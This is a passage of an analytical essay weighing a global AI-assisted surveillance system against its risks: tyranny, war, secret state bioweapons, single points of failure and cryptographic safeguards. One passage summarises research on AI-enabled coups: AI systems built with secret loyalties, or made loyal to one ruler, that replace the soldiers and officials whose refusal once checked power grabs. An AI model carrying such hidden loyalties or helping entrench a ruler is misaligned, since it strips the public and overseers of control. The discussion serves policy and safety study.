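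Showing that the purchases worked is harder, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how much the same kind of weather affected unrest in prefectures with different amounts of AI. Where the security agencies' stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, weather that usually encourages unrest had about a quarter less effect. Where the agencies had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies, which makes it less likely that modern, well-run local government explains the result.

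The quarter is an estimate, and the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half. Fewer protests also don't necessarily make a regime last longer, and Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability depends mainly on AI. They also found that two years after winning a first contract from a security agency in a restless area, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. One government's demand for control can therefore make the tools better and more widely available, so the effect could grow.

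*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu, examines how digital surveillance changed local government in China. Counties introduced surveillance systems at different times, so Xu could compare the changes in counties that had just adopted one with those in counties that had not. After adoption, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods.

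Xu's explanation is that a dictator who doesn't know who his enemies are has to keep everybody reasonably content. Once he can identify them, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu's study is the nearest thing to a direct test of Tabarrok's claim that surveillance removes a ruler's reasons to serve his subjects, and it supports the claim. But both studies concern local officials in a state that was already authoritarian, so they can't show what would happen if a democracy built the same system.

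The cross-country evidence that surveillance helps dictatorships survive is suggestive at best. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright counted 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, of which 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017. On average, the survivors had used more digital repression than those that collapsed. But a rich and secure regime can afford better technology, so its wealth may explain both its survival and its surveillance.

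### How could a tyranny become permanent?

Autocracies with strong surveillance have fallen. In 1989 the Stasi had roughly one full-time employee for every 180 East Germans, besides its informers, and the regime still collapsed within a few months. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that no totalitarian state has even come close to the dominance it would need to last indefinitely. Such a state would have to control much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. These are good reasons to doubt that surveillance alone makes a regime permanent. But worldwide surveillance could prevent several of the ways in which past regimes fell.

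Protest movements succeed when they grow faster than the police can react. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and many people who had kept their opinions to themselves saw from the size of the crowd that they were not alone. The Stasi had informers in most opposition groups, but it could not track everybody's mood and plans. Software that analysed all conversations could pick out the people most likely to start a movement, and the police could detain them before the first march.

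Suppressing political opposition would be much easier than stopping a lone attacker with a plague. Political organisers have to talk to other people, and a regime can survive missing many of them. Catching 90 percent of attackers would be useless against a weapon that can kill billions in one release, but a movement that lost 90 percent of its organisers would probably fail. A panopticon could therefore keep a dictator in power even if it were too unreliable to protect civilization. AI matters a great deal here because no state could employ enough people to listen to everyone.

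Dictators have also fallen because their own forces would not fight for them. The police and soldiers in Leipzig did not shoot. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In August 2024 Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled after the army declined to enforce a curfew against protesters. A government watching the whole world at the Stasi's ratio of officers to population would need about 44 million officers, and many of them would have relatives among the people they watched. But reviewing a panopticon's false alarms would take about 28,000 people, few enough for a ruler to choose each one for loyalty.

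In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, but AI systems built to obey could do their work. Davidson and colleagues fear three things: AI systems that the head of a state or company has openly made loyal to himself, AI systems with built-in secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower route. States have treated their citizens well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did that work, rulers would lose one of their main reasons to care what citizens want.

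Both papers rely on argument rather than measurement, and they discuss AI more capable than surveillance alone would require. The Chinese evidence points weakly in the same direction. A year after police departments bought facial-recognition AI, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. But people would still have to make the arrests. At one extra officer for every 1,000 people, a worldwide panopticon would need eight million police on the ground, and they could refuse orders until machines were able to replace them.

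Dictatorships are also vulnerable when a leader dies. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan observes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Choosing a successor in advance may not preserve the regime. Francisco Franco groomed Juan Carlos to continue his dictatorship in Spain, but the new king helped dismantle it.

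Dictators have most to fear from the people around them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. A ruler might therefore gain more security from listening to all his generals' conversations than from monitoring every student. But he would have to trust whoever ran the surveillance system, and that person would be well placed to replace him.

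Future AI might solve the problem of succession more completely. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a regime could in principle last for millions of years by entrusting its laws or its founder's wishes to AI systems, keeping many identical copies, and having them correct any that changed. This would require AI that could run a state and would reliably do what its makers intended. A panopticon built mainly to recognise weapons would not have such AI. But dynasties can manage some successions without it. North Korea's ruling family has passed power from father to son twice since 1948.

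Finally, people under a dictatorship have often had help from outside. Thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary in the summer of 1989, and millions more could compare their lives with the life they saw on West German television. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 started from a province he did not control. Under a single world regime, people would have nowhere to flee, no foreign base and no visibly better country to compare with their own.

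AI matters less here than Bostrom's call for strong global governance, although a country far ahead in AI might find it easier to dominate the others. Bostrom notes that, for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. States could instead agree on common rules for surveillance and stay independent in everything else, which would preserve at least some refuges. But the more reliably those rules prevented countries from offering privacy, the less useful the refuges would be to dissidents.

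### How likely is lasting world totalitarianism?

Caplan gives the best-known estimate in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. He puts a 5 percent chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand years. He repeats the estimate in a 2008 post on the economics blog Econlib, where he also argues that turning to world government to deal with catastrophic risks could easily prepare the way for a worse one.

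Caplan also guesses how the chance depends on the number of independent countries. He puts it at 0.1 percent if that number never falls during the next thousand years, and at 25 percent if it falls to one. By these guesses, a single world government makes the danger 250 times as likely. He does not think a world government would usually become totalitarian, even over a thousand years.

Caplan openly admits that these numbers are "guesswork". He considered how the Soviet, Nazi and Maoist regimes had ended and what might have saved them, then chose figures that seemed reasonable to him, without using a model or data set. There has never been a world government, so nobody can check how often one turns totalitarian. His figures also predate almost all the AI surveillance described above.

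In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as a kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the permanent collapse of civilization. He distinguishes dystopias that a few people impose on everyone else from those that most people want and those that nobody wants but competition brings about. His table of estimated existential risks over the next hundred years has no separate line for tyranny. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, refers readers to Caplan and Ord, which suggests that few people have tried to estimate this risk.

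Some people doubt that any regime could last so long. *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, a forum discussion, asks how people could plausibly remain oppressed for more than a hundred generations. One participant replies that a regime might genetically engineer its subjects to be docile, or use mind-reading technology to detect revolt. These are speculations, and the doubt is reasonable. But a hundred generations is more than two thousand years, and a tyranny could be far worse than the disaster it prevented without lasting nearly that long.

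Suppose again that the regime would halve the value of everyone's life. Every 12 years of it would then do as much harm as one disaster at Bostrom's threshold. The table shows how much a panopticon could raise the chance of such a regime before the added risk cancelled the benefit of preventing one otherwise certain disaster.

| Length of the tyranny | Equivalent number of disasters | Increase in risk that cancels the benefit |
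|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.5 | 40 percentage points |
| 100 years | about 8 | 12 percentage points |
| 1,000 years | about 83 | 1.2 percentage points |

People could accept a considerable risk of tyranny if they think tyrannies always collapse within a generation, but hardly any if they think one could last a thousand years. Caplan's guesses differ by far more than 1.2 points depending on whether there is a world government, and nobody can estimate the real increase precisely enough to tell whether it exceeds that figure.

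The calculation changes if the technology would kill everyone, because extinction would take away all the value of the following thousand years, while this tyranny would take away half. A panopticon that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point could raise the chance of such a tyranny by almost two points and still do more good than harm. Tabarrok's argument is much stronger against a panopticon meant to prevent a recoverable disaster than against one that is the only protection from extinction. People who consider life under a permanent tyranny worse than no life at all would disagree that extinction is the greater loss.

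### Would it be safer to build the system in calm?

Even a system that nobody was using could be dangerous. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rules for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and somebody might eventually misuse them out of panic, malice or misguided self-confidence.

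Bostrom replies that building a panopticon with good intentions need not raise the overall risk of totalitarianism. If people begin during a comparatively calm time, they may prevent a more dangerous project that others would have rushed through in a crisis. Suppose a carefully designed system would have a 5 percent chance of leading to tyranny, and one built in panic a 20 percent chance. If the careful system reliably prevented the panicked one, building it early would lower the risk of tyranny whenever the chance of a panicked project would otherwise be above 25 percent.

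Bostrom's reply is strongest in the situation Tabarrok supposes, where people know that a civilization-destroying technology is coming. A rushed project might then be 80 percent likely, and waiting would carry a 16 percent risk of tyranny, compared with 5 percent for building carefully now. When the danger is only a vague possibility, a rushed project is much less likely, so the reply is much weaker.

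However, the careful system works only if its safeguards hold once the crisis comes. In 1978, after the Church Committee's findings, Congress required the government to obtain orders from a special court before it wiretapped people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to do some of this wiretapping without court orders, and Congress later legalised part of the practice in what became Section 702. The president could quickly set aside rules made in calmer times because the NSA already had the equipment. A panopticon on standby would put any government in the same position, with far more equipment.

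Bostrom also says that protection against mass destruction might be worth a higher risk of totalitarianism. He is right in principle, because tyranny is not infinitely worse than other disasters, and anyone who rejects all risk of it would have to accept any amount of destruction instead.

Another reply, from one of Tabarrok's readers, is that humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, and that temporary surveillance of particular activities could be best until protective technology catches up. If there were a 0.5 percent chance each year that somebody would capture the system and use it to entrench himself, the risk would be about 10 percent over 20 years, compared with 39 percent over a century. Ending the system on time would therefore remove most of the risk, but it wouldn't undo a capture that had already happened.

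Tabarrok answered that this works only if people have a reliable way to take the powers back, and that Bostrom does not describe one. Rulers who depend on a panopticon have a strong incentive to say that the dangerous period isn't over, and secrecy about the weapon would make that claim hard to challenge. Singapore's government could close TraceTogether when the pandemic eased because its hold on power did not depend on the app. A government that had used a panopticon to defeat its opponents would have reason to fear their retaliation once the system was gone.

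## Could the system itself make a catastrophe more likely?

Someone who cares only about preventing devastation should still reject a panopticon if it would cause more disasters than it stopped. Bostrom grants in a footnote that this is possible. For example, leaders with powerful surveillance might be more likely to make foolish decisions that expose civilization to accidents, though he thinks they might equally be less likely to.

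A panopticon poses four more specific dangers. It could lead to war with countries that refuse to join, help governments develop terrible weapons in secret, drive more people to want mass destruction, or leave civilization dependent on a single defence. War and dependence would remain dangers even if honest people ran a well-designed system. The other two come mainly from a bad system, although a good one would not remove them entirely.

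### Forcing unwilling states to join

If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom thinks it would be "unacceptable if even a single state" failed to prevent misuse, whether by surveillance or in some other way. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it is well governed and refuses only because its constitution protects privacy. He doesn't say how far other states could go to make it comply. But he notes that the power his argument supports need not be limited to "fully legitimate means".

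The case for forcing a country to join depends on the weapon. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, so a country of ten million people would contain about ten. With the easy bomb, these people could destroy cities mainly in their own country, because they would have to put on a tag when they travelled abroad. Unless they smuggled out finished bombs, other states could leave that country alone without much danger to themselves. A pathogen released there would spread to everyone else, so other states would have a strong reason to force the country to join.

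They would probably start with sanctions, which might not work. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, despite years of foreign pressure. If sanctions failed, the remaining option would be force, and a war against a nuclear power could devastate civilization. Suppose leaving a country out of the system carried a 10 percent chance of a devastating attack. Invading it would make the world safer only if the war carried less than a 10 percent chance of devastation. The war's risk would have to be lower still if some attackers would escape the occupiers.

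If governments went to war to impose mass surveillance on a country, the defeated country would be one of the hardest places in the world to run it, with wrecked power lines and millions of people on the move. In 2007 the United States had more than 150,000 troops in Iraq, and they could not stop insurgents from making roadside bombs. The Iraq war also shows that governments can attack a country by mistake, since the invaders justified it by citing weapons of mass destruction that did not exist.

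Even countries that joined willingly would have to prove to each other that their systems worked. They could let foreign inspectors see the recordings, but these would include the activities of soldiers and weapons engineers, who wear tags too. If the recordings revealed where a country kept its mobile missiles, a rival could destroy them all in a surprise attack. A Type-2a vulnerability is so dangerous because it creates this kind of temptation to strike first. If governments instead exempted their armed forces, they could hide a weapons programme behind the exemption.

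Bostrom suggests that better surveillance might help states verify disarmament treaties, but he finds it equally plausible that it would make war between states more likely unless they had a reliable way to settle disputes. He also expects agreement on strong global governance to be slow, because by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. A superpower strong enough to impose the system on everyone could act faster. But its rivals would see it gaining that strength, and might fight while they still had a chance of winning.

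A world government would not necessarily end the danger of war. Bostrom suggests that it might keep nuclear weapons as "a buffer against any breakout attempt" by a state that tried to rearm. Tabarrok objects that if the government had to use them, it would hardly matter whether the world was formally one country or many. Civil wars can be as deadly as wars between states. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed an estimated 20 million people or more.

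The best reply is that a danger this serious would give almost every government its own reason to join. Bostrom mentions the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined without a war. But industry soon had affordable substitutes, and giving up the chemicals did not expose a country's military secrets or change how it governed its people. A panopticon treaty would require much more, and against a sufficiently deadly pathogen it would fail if even one country refused to join.

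### Who decides for humanity?

A country might also refuse because it did not trust the states that wrote the rules. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed that governments should treat threats to humankind's survival as security threats, as they already do threats to the nation. He drew on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to the survival of what people value. But he warned that treating these dangers as national security problems could make them worse.

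Hobson and Corry (2023), in a reply also titled *Existential security*, think the proposal could help powerful states extend their control. Nobody can protect "humanity" without first deciding what threatens it and which emergency measures are acceptable. They expect "a global security elite" to make these decisions within the existing hierarchy of states, so the measures might serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They point out that people have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilization against people they classed as savages.

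Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat, such as an approaching army, is usually direct and eventually passes, while a risk is only a possibility of future harm, and there will always be more risks. If governments may take emergency measures against mere risks, the emergency could continue indefinitely. They cite Bostrom's hypothesis as the most dramatic example so far of where this thinking can lead.

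In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković replies that they have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. This is a fair reading of Bostrom, but it doesn't answer the objection. Somebody has to judge how large the threat is, and we should expect high estimates if the judge gains power from them.

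Hobson and Corry's argument does not show that the dangers are unreal, or that a common defence would always serve the strong. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, defends the idea of existential security. He argues that nuclear war is an objective threat to humanity's existence, and that the liberal international order has put maintaining existing nuclear arrangements ahead of removing that threat. Those arrangements also illustrate Hobson and Corry's worry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and requires its other members to give up such weapons. If the great powers modelled a panopticon treaty on this one, they might exempt their own laboratories, and other countries would have a good reason not to sign.

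### When governments make the weapons

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons. At the same time, it was starting a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, using germs that already existed in nature. Around the beginning of the 1970s, its highest leaders decided to use the new techniques of genetic engineering to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war. One branch of the programme, codenamed Ferment, worked on weapons against people, and another, Ekology, worked on weapons against animals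 and crops. Much of the research took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

Estimates of the programme's size differ widely. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the total at about 70,000 people, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers at Biopreparat. FAS's *Biological Weapons* puts it at 25,000 to 32,000, and adds that the programme developed and stockpiled agents for delivery by long-range missile, among other means. Even the lower figure is far larger than anything a terrorist group has managed.

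The Soviet Union watched its own people closely, but this did not prevent its biological weapons programme and probably helped to hide it. Chas (2022) notes that the programme's full extent became known only in the 1990s, after insiders had defected. A government with a panopticon would be much more likely to catch potential defectors before they left. It could also force scientists to take part. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet secret police arrested many microbiologists in the 1930s to exploit their expertise cheaply, and put some of them to work in prison research groups.

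Weapons programmes can cause accidental disasters. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a Soviet military institute, unknowingly infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine. He then travelled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people. All three died, but the health authorities kept the disease from spreading further. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the outbreak ended there, but an engineered virus that leaked might keep spreading.

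The danger can also outlast the government that created it. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive programme and admitted in 1992 that it had broken the convention, although Russian officials have since denied this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that analysts still worry about the security of Russia's pathogen collections and the possibility that other countries will recruit former Soviet weapons scientists. A state programme can therefore help the small groups that a panopticon is meant to stop.

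Tabarrok goes further and claims that a global surveillance state would deliberately look for black balls. It would develop biological weapons, killer drones and other tools of control to stay far ahead of its subjects technologically. He even suggests that such a state might create pandemics to keep its position.

The Soviet case supports only part of this claim. It shows that a government can secretly prepare for mass killing while promising not to, but the Soviet Union was not a secure world state. Zilinskas attributes the decision partly to the dangers Soviet leaders saw abroad. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and a plague would be a poor weapon against dissidents it could arrest. Bostrom adds that today a ruler who killed much of his own population would usually provoke revolts and ruin the economy. An AI police force and robot workers could remove those restraints,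 but they would also weaken the motive, since the ruler could stay rich and safe without killing anyone.

However, Zilinskas gives a second explanation that doesn't depend on foreign rivals. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and biologists "play[ed] the military card", promising new weapons so that they could bring genetic engineering into the country. A world government would also have scientists who want money and officials who want larger departments. The danger is much greater if many separate states run their own panopticons, because they would have rivals to fear and better means of keeping secrets.

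Good design could greatly reduce the risk of secret state weapons. A programme with thousands of scientists would be hard to hide from a system that also monitored government laboratories and reported to people outside the government. The risk comes mainly from systems that exempt the state, and most governments would probably insist on that exemption.

### Could repression create more attackers?

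Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as a roughly fixed share of the population. Ćirković argues that governments can make it larger, and that totalitarianism leads a significant fraction of its members to want destruction. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. Later, she receives a radio message from an alien civilization warning her not to answer. By then she despises humanity, so she replies and invites the aliens to invade.

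Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which governments increase surveillance to stop a few attackers, the surveillance becomes oppressive, and the oppression makes more people want revenge on the world. Governments would then respond with still more surveillance. He recommends fighting totalitarian movements and helping radicalised people change their minds, though he allows that something like a panopticon might still be necessary if we are unlucky.

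A novel can make this process believable, but can't show how often it happens. In the same book, Ye Wenjie's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turns against humanity because of environmental destruction rather than repression.

Studies of real terrorism give the idea some support. Piazza (2015), in *Repression and Terrorism*, compared 149 countries between 1981 and 2006 and distinguished nine types of repression. Countries had more domestic terrorism when they used forms of repression that closed off peaceful dissent and increased the grievances of particular groups. Forms that made terrorism harder or riskier did not discernibly reduce it. Such comparisons can't easily separate cause from effect, because governments also become more repressive after attacks. A study published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism tries to address this problem by using the timing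 of events to test whether repression triggers retaliatory attacks. Timing is useful evidence, but a worsening conflict could cause both the repression and the attacks.

Repression doesn't always produce more terrorism. In *Autocracies and Terrorism*, Wilson and Piazza examined 161 countries between 1970 and 2006 and found that single-party dictatorships consistently suffered less terrorism than other kinds of government. They link this to these regimes' ability to both coerce possible opponents and win them over with jobs, status or other benefits. A repressive state that also gives people something to lose may therefore have very little terrorism.

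A panopticon might undo that combination. If surveillance makes rulers rely more on coercion and less on benefits, as Xu Xu found in Chinese counties, it could weaken what kept terrorism low in the countries Wilson and Piazza examined. Wilson and Piazza also measured attacks, not how many people wanted to carry them out. A police state may have few attacks because angry people lack the means, which a Type-1 technology would give them.

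None of these studies measures the apocalyptic residual. Most terrorists want to change a government or free a territory, and would not kill everyone to do it. Repression may therefore create many rebels for every one who wants to destroy civilization.

Suppose a panopticon nevertheless doubled the residual. By the reasoning that led Bostrom to expect little from halving it, doubling it would make the difference between safety and devastation in only about 7.5 percent of cases. Doubling it would do more harm if one release of the weapon could kill billions. A system that stopped 99.99 percent of attackers would have a 45 percent chance of stopping all of them if there were 8,000, but only a 20 percent chance if there were 16,000.

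An honest system that left people free to protest would avoid the kind of repression Piazza found most dangerous. But it could still create enemies if it detained people on weak evidence. If a government locked up 100 innocent people for each of 8,000 plotters, and one in 1,000 of those innocent people later wanted revenge on the whole world, the detentions would add 800 people to the residual. Bostrom's milder policy of keeping suspects away from the necessary equipment would avoid most of this.

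### Relying on a single defence

A panopticon would also give attackers a new target. Someone who wanted to destroy civilization could get a job in the system, or hack into it, and then suppress the alarm that would have exposed him. If members of the residual were no more common among the 28,000 reviewers than elsewhere, the chance that at least one reviewer belonged to it would be about 3 percent. But attackers would have a reason to apply, so the real chance could be much higher. Random assignment would limit the harm one reviewer could do, since he could ignore only the alarms sent to him. An engineer who could change the software would be far more dangerous.

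Careful employers sometimes miss such people. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory, had mailed the letters. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker's job was to help protect the country from such an attack.

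Hackers have already turned surveillance systems against their owners. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used wiretapping software built into Vodafone's network in Greece to listen to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials said hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. These systems were far smaller than a panopticon, and their operators had strong reasons to protect them.

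A panopticon would hold information even more valuable to an attacker. Its software would need details of how the weapon is made to recognise someone making it. Anyone who stole those details might learn how to make the weapon, and anyone who could search the recordings might watch experts at work in their laboratories. Designers could reduce this danger by keeping the most sensitive information in a few secure places, but the system would have to recognise the weapon wherever someone might build it.

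Bostrom adds that some faults in a well-intentioned system may appear only after it has run normally for a while. He also worries that a system that worked perfectly might still inspire others to build copies without its democratic safeguards, which honest designers could do little to prevent.

Separate national systems would make it harder for one hacker or one bad update to disable surveillance everywhere. But they wouldn't necessarily make a devastating attack less likely. If one release of a pathogen is enough, every national system has to work. If ten independent systems each had a 99 percent chance of getting through a year without a serious failure, the chance that all ten did would be only about 90 percent. Several different defences protecting the same people would be safer, because an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

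A government that trusted its panopticon might neglect its other defences. Suppose that vaccines and other defences would prevent devastation 95 percent of the time, and that a panopticon alone would prevent it 92 percent of the time. If their failures were independent, having both would reduce the chance of devastation to 0.4 percent. But if the government stopped paying for the other defences once it had the panopticon, the chance would be 8 percent, compared with 5 percent if it had never built the panopticon.

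Israel had come to rely heavily on cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns along its border with Gaza, and had fewer soldiers there than it turned out to need. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used drones to disable parts of the system, and its fighters broke through in many places. The attackers killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had also obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack and misjudged it, so the technology was only part of the failure.

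Neglect is easier to avoid than a war over membership, because a government can keep paying for other protection. Bostrom recommends more work on air filtration, disease monitoring and public health. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that preparing the world for pandemics would cost about $31 billion a year, less than 3 percent of the $1.1 trillion that a panopticon would cost on Bostrom's figures. But they also found a shortfall of about $10 billion a year, even though governments had no panopticon to rely on and COVID-19 had recently killed millions of people.

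## Could the watchers be constrained, or the system made temporary?

Tabarrok's stronger claim, that a panopticon would certainly do more harm than good, applies only if nobody finds new ways to constrain the state. Cryptography could keep officials from seeing most of what the system records. Citizens could watch the officials, courts could enforce legal limits, and companies could refuse to supply the technology. A government could also keep the system switched off until an emergency, or give it an expiry date.

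### Structured transparency

Under structured transparency, several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate. Bostrom adds that each decision-maker would receive only the information they legitimately need, with names and faces removed where the purpose allows. He thinks there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job very well and is "somewhat resistant" to other uses.

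In a 2018 talk, the researcher Ben Garfinkel used the example of a bomb-sniffing dog to explain the idea. A police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb also sees everything else in it. If a dog sniffs the bag instead, the officer learns only whether there is a bomb, and the owner can hear whether the dog barked. An accurate dog therefore improves privacy and accountability without reducing security.

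Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, divide the task into five components. Applied to Bostrom's camera tags, they would mean the following:

- **Input privacy.** Computers analyse the recordings, but the people who run the computers can't see them.
- **Output privacy.** An officer who receives an alert can't use it to work out anything else about the wearer's day.
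- **Input verification.** The officer can confirm that the recording really came from that tag and that nobody forged it.
- **Output verification.** An auditor can confirm that the approved software produced the alert, without watching the recording.
- **Flow governance.** Nobody can change these arrangements without the agreement of everyone who has a recognised stake in them.

Ordinary institutions find this difficult for three reasons. Once somebody has a copy of data, no technical barrier stops him from reusing it. It is also hard to reveal one fact without revealing others. A driving licence that proves a customer's age, for example, also shows her address. And a supervisor who checks how officers use sensitive recordings usually has to see the recordings too, so somebody else has to watch the supervisor. Trask and colleagues believe that cryptography can do a great deal about the last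 two problems but can never truly solve the problem of copying.

Garfinkel adds that software is easier to audit than people. Some NSA employees looked up their partners and former partners, often enough for the agency to have a slang word for it, "LOVEINT". Software has no personal motive for such searches, and it can reliably log every search a human makes. He also describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A government could use them to prove that it had applied the same approved rule to everybody while keeping the rule secret. This would be valuable in a panopticon because the detection rule might contain details of the weapon.

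### Matching encrypted lists

Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, built a working example. The FBI once looked for bank robbers by collecting the numbers of about 150,000 phones that had been near three banks when somebody robbed them. Only one phone had been near all three, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. But the FBI had also obtained the numbers of some 149,999 other people. Segal and colleagues show how several agencies could find the one number without seeing the rest:

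1. The phone companies encrypt every number with the public keys of all the agencies. This encryption has a random element, so two copies of the same number look different.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a layer of a second kind, using a temporary key. The other agencies' layers still hide the numbers.
3. When every agency has had its turn, only the second kind of encryption remains. It always turns the same number into the same code, so the agencies can see which codes are on all three lists.
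4. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and then nobody can read the numbers.
5. Otherwise, the agencies decrypt the matching codes and nothing else.

The second kind of encryption raises each number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by a prime. Suppose the phone number is 5, the prime is 23, and two agencies have chosen the powers 3 and 7. The first agency turns 5 into 10, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. The second turns 10 into 14. If the second agency goes first, 5 becomes 17 and then 14. The order makes no difference, so the same phone number always ends up as the same code. Real systems use far larger numbers, so guessing the powers is impractical. The whole comparison of 150,000 numbers took 10.5 minutes on three servers.

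Investigators in a panopticon could use encrypted matching to look for people who had bought all the ingredients of a weapon. If a weapon needed three materials, and 1 percent of the world's population bought each one independently, about 8,000 people would be on all three lists, and investigators would learn only those names. But if the ingredients were glass, metal and batteries, nearly everyone would be on all three lists, and the search would reveal nearly everyone's name. Encrypted matching therefore works best against weapons with uncommon ingredients, but a panopticon is least necessary for stopping those weapons.

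Interpreting encrypted video is much harder than matching lists. Trask and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, takes heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. If it made the AI analysis of each person's video a thousand times as expensive, the annual cost per person would rise from the $53 estimated earlier to $53,000. Covering everyone would then cost more than three times world GDP. It would be cheaper for each tag to analyse its own video and send only alarms, much as the dog does. But the wearer would have to trust the tag's software, and anyone who could update it could change what set off the alarm.

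### What cryptography cannot settle

The agencies in this protocol hold separate keys so that no single one can misuse the data. Requiring more keys makes abuse less likely, but also raises the chance that someone will block a legitimate search. Suppose there are five key-holders, each with a 10 percent chance of approving an abusive request and a 5 percent chance of refusing a legitimate one or being unreachable. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

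| Keys required | Chance that an abusive request succeeds | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring four of five key-holders to agree looks like a good compromise, provided they are independent. If one president could dismiss all five and choose their successors, the chance of abuse would be close to the chance that the president wanted it. In the protocol designed by Segal and colleagues, all the key-holders are government agencies. Even a board that the law describes as independent may not be protected from dismissal. The Trump administration dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had investigated the NSA's phone programme. Tuccille (2026), in *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702*, reports that the board's status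 was still unresolved in June 2026, pending a lawsuit over the dismissals. Key-holders in several countries would be harder to replace, but they might also refuse a legitimate request because of an unrelated dispute.

Somebody also has to write the detection rule, and the same cryptography can protect a program that looks for people building a weapon or one that looks for people printing leaflets. A zero-knowledge proof would show that officials had followed the approved rule, but not that the rule was good. Trask and colleagues make the same point about companies, which could use perfectly encrypted data to manipulate their customers.

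Segal and colleagues want the public to be able to read and challenge the procedures for any surveillance that affects people who are not suspects. This would be only partly possible with a panopticon. Parliament could debate the system's purpose in public, but if the detection rule revealed how to make the weapon, only a few people could safely check that the software matched that purpose.

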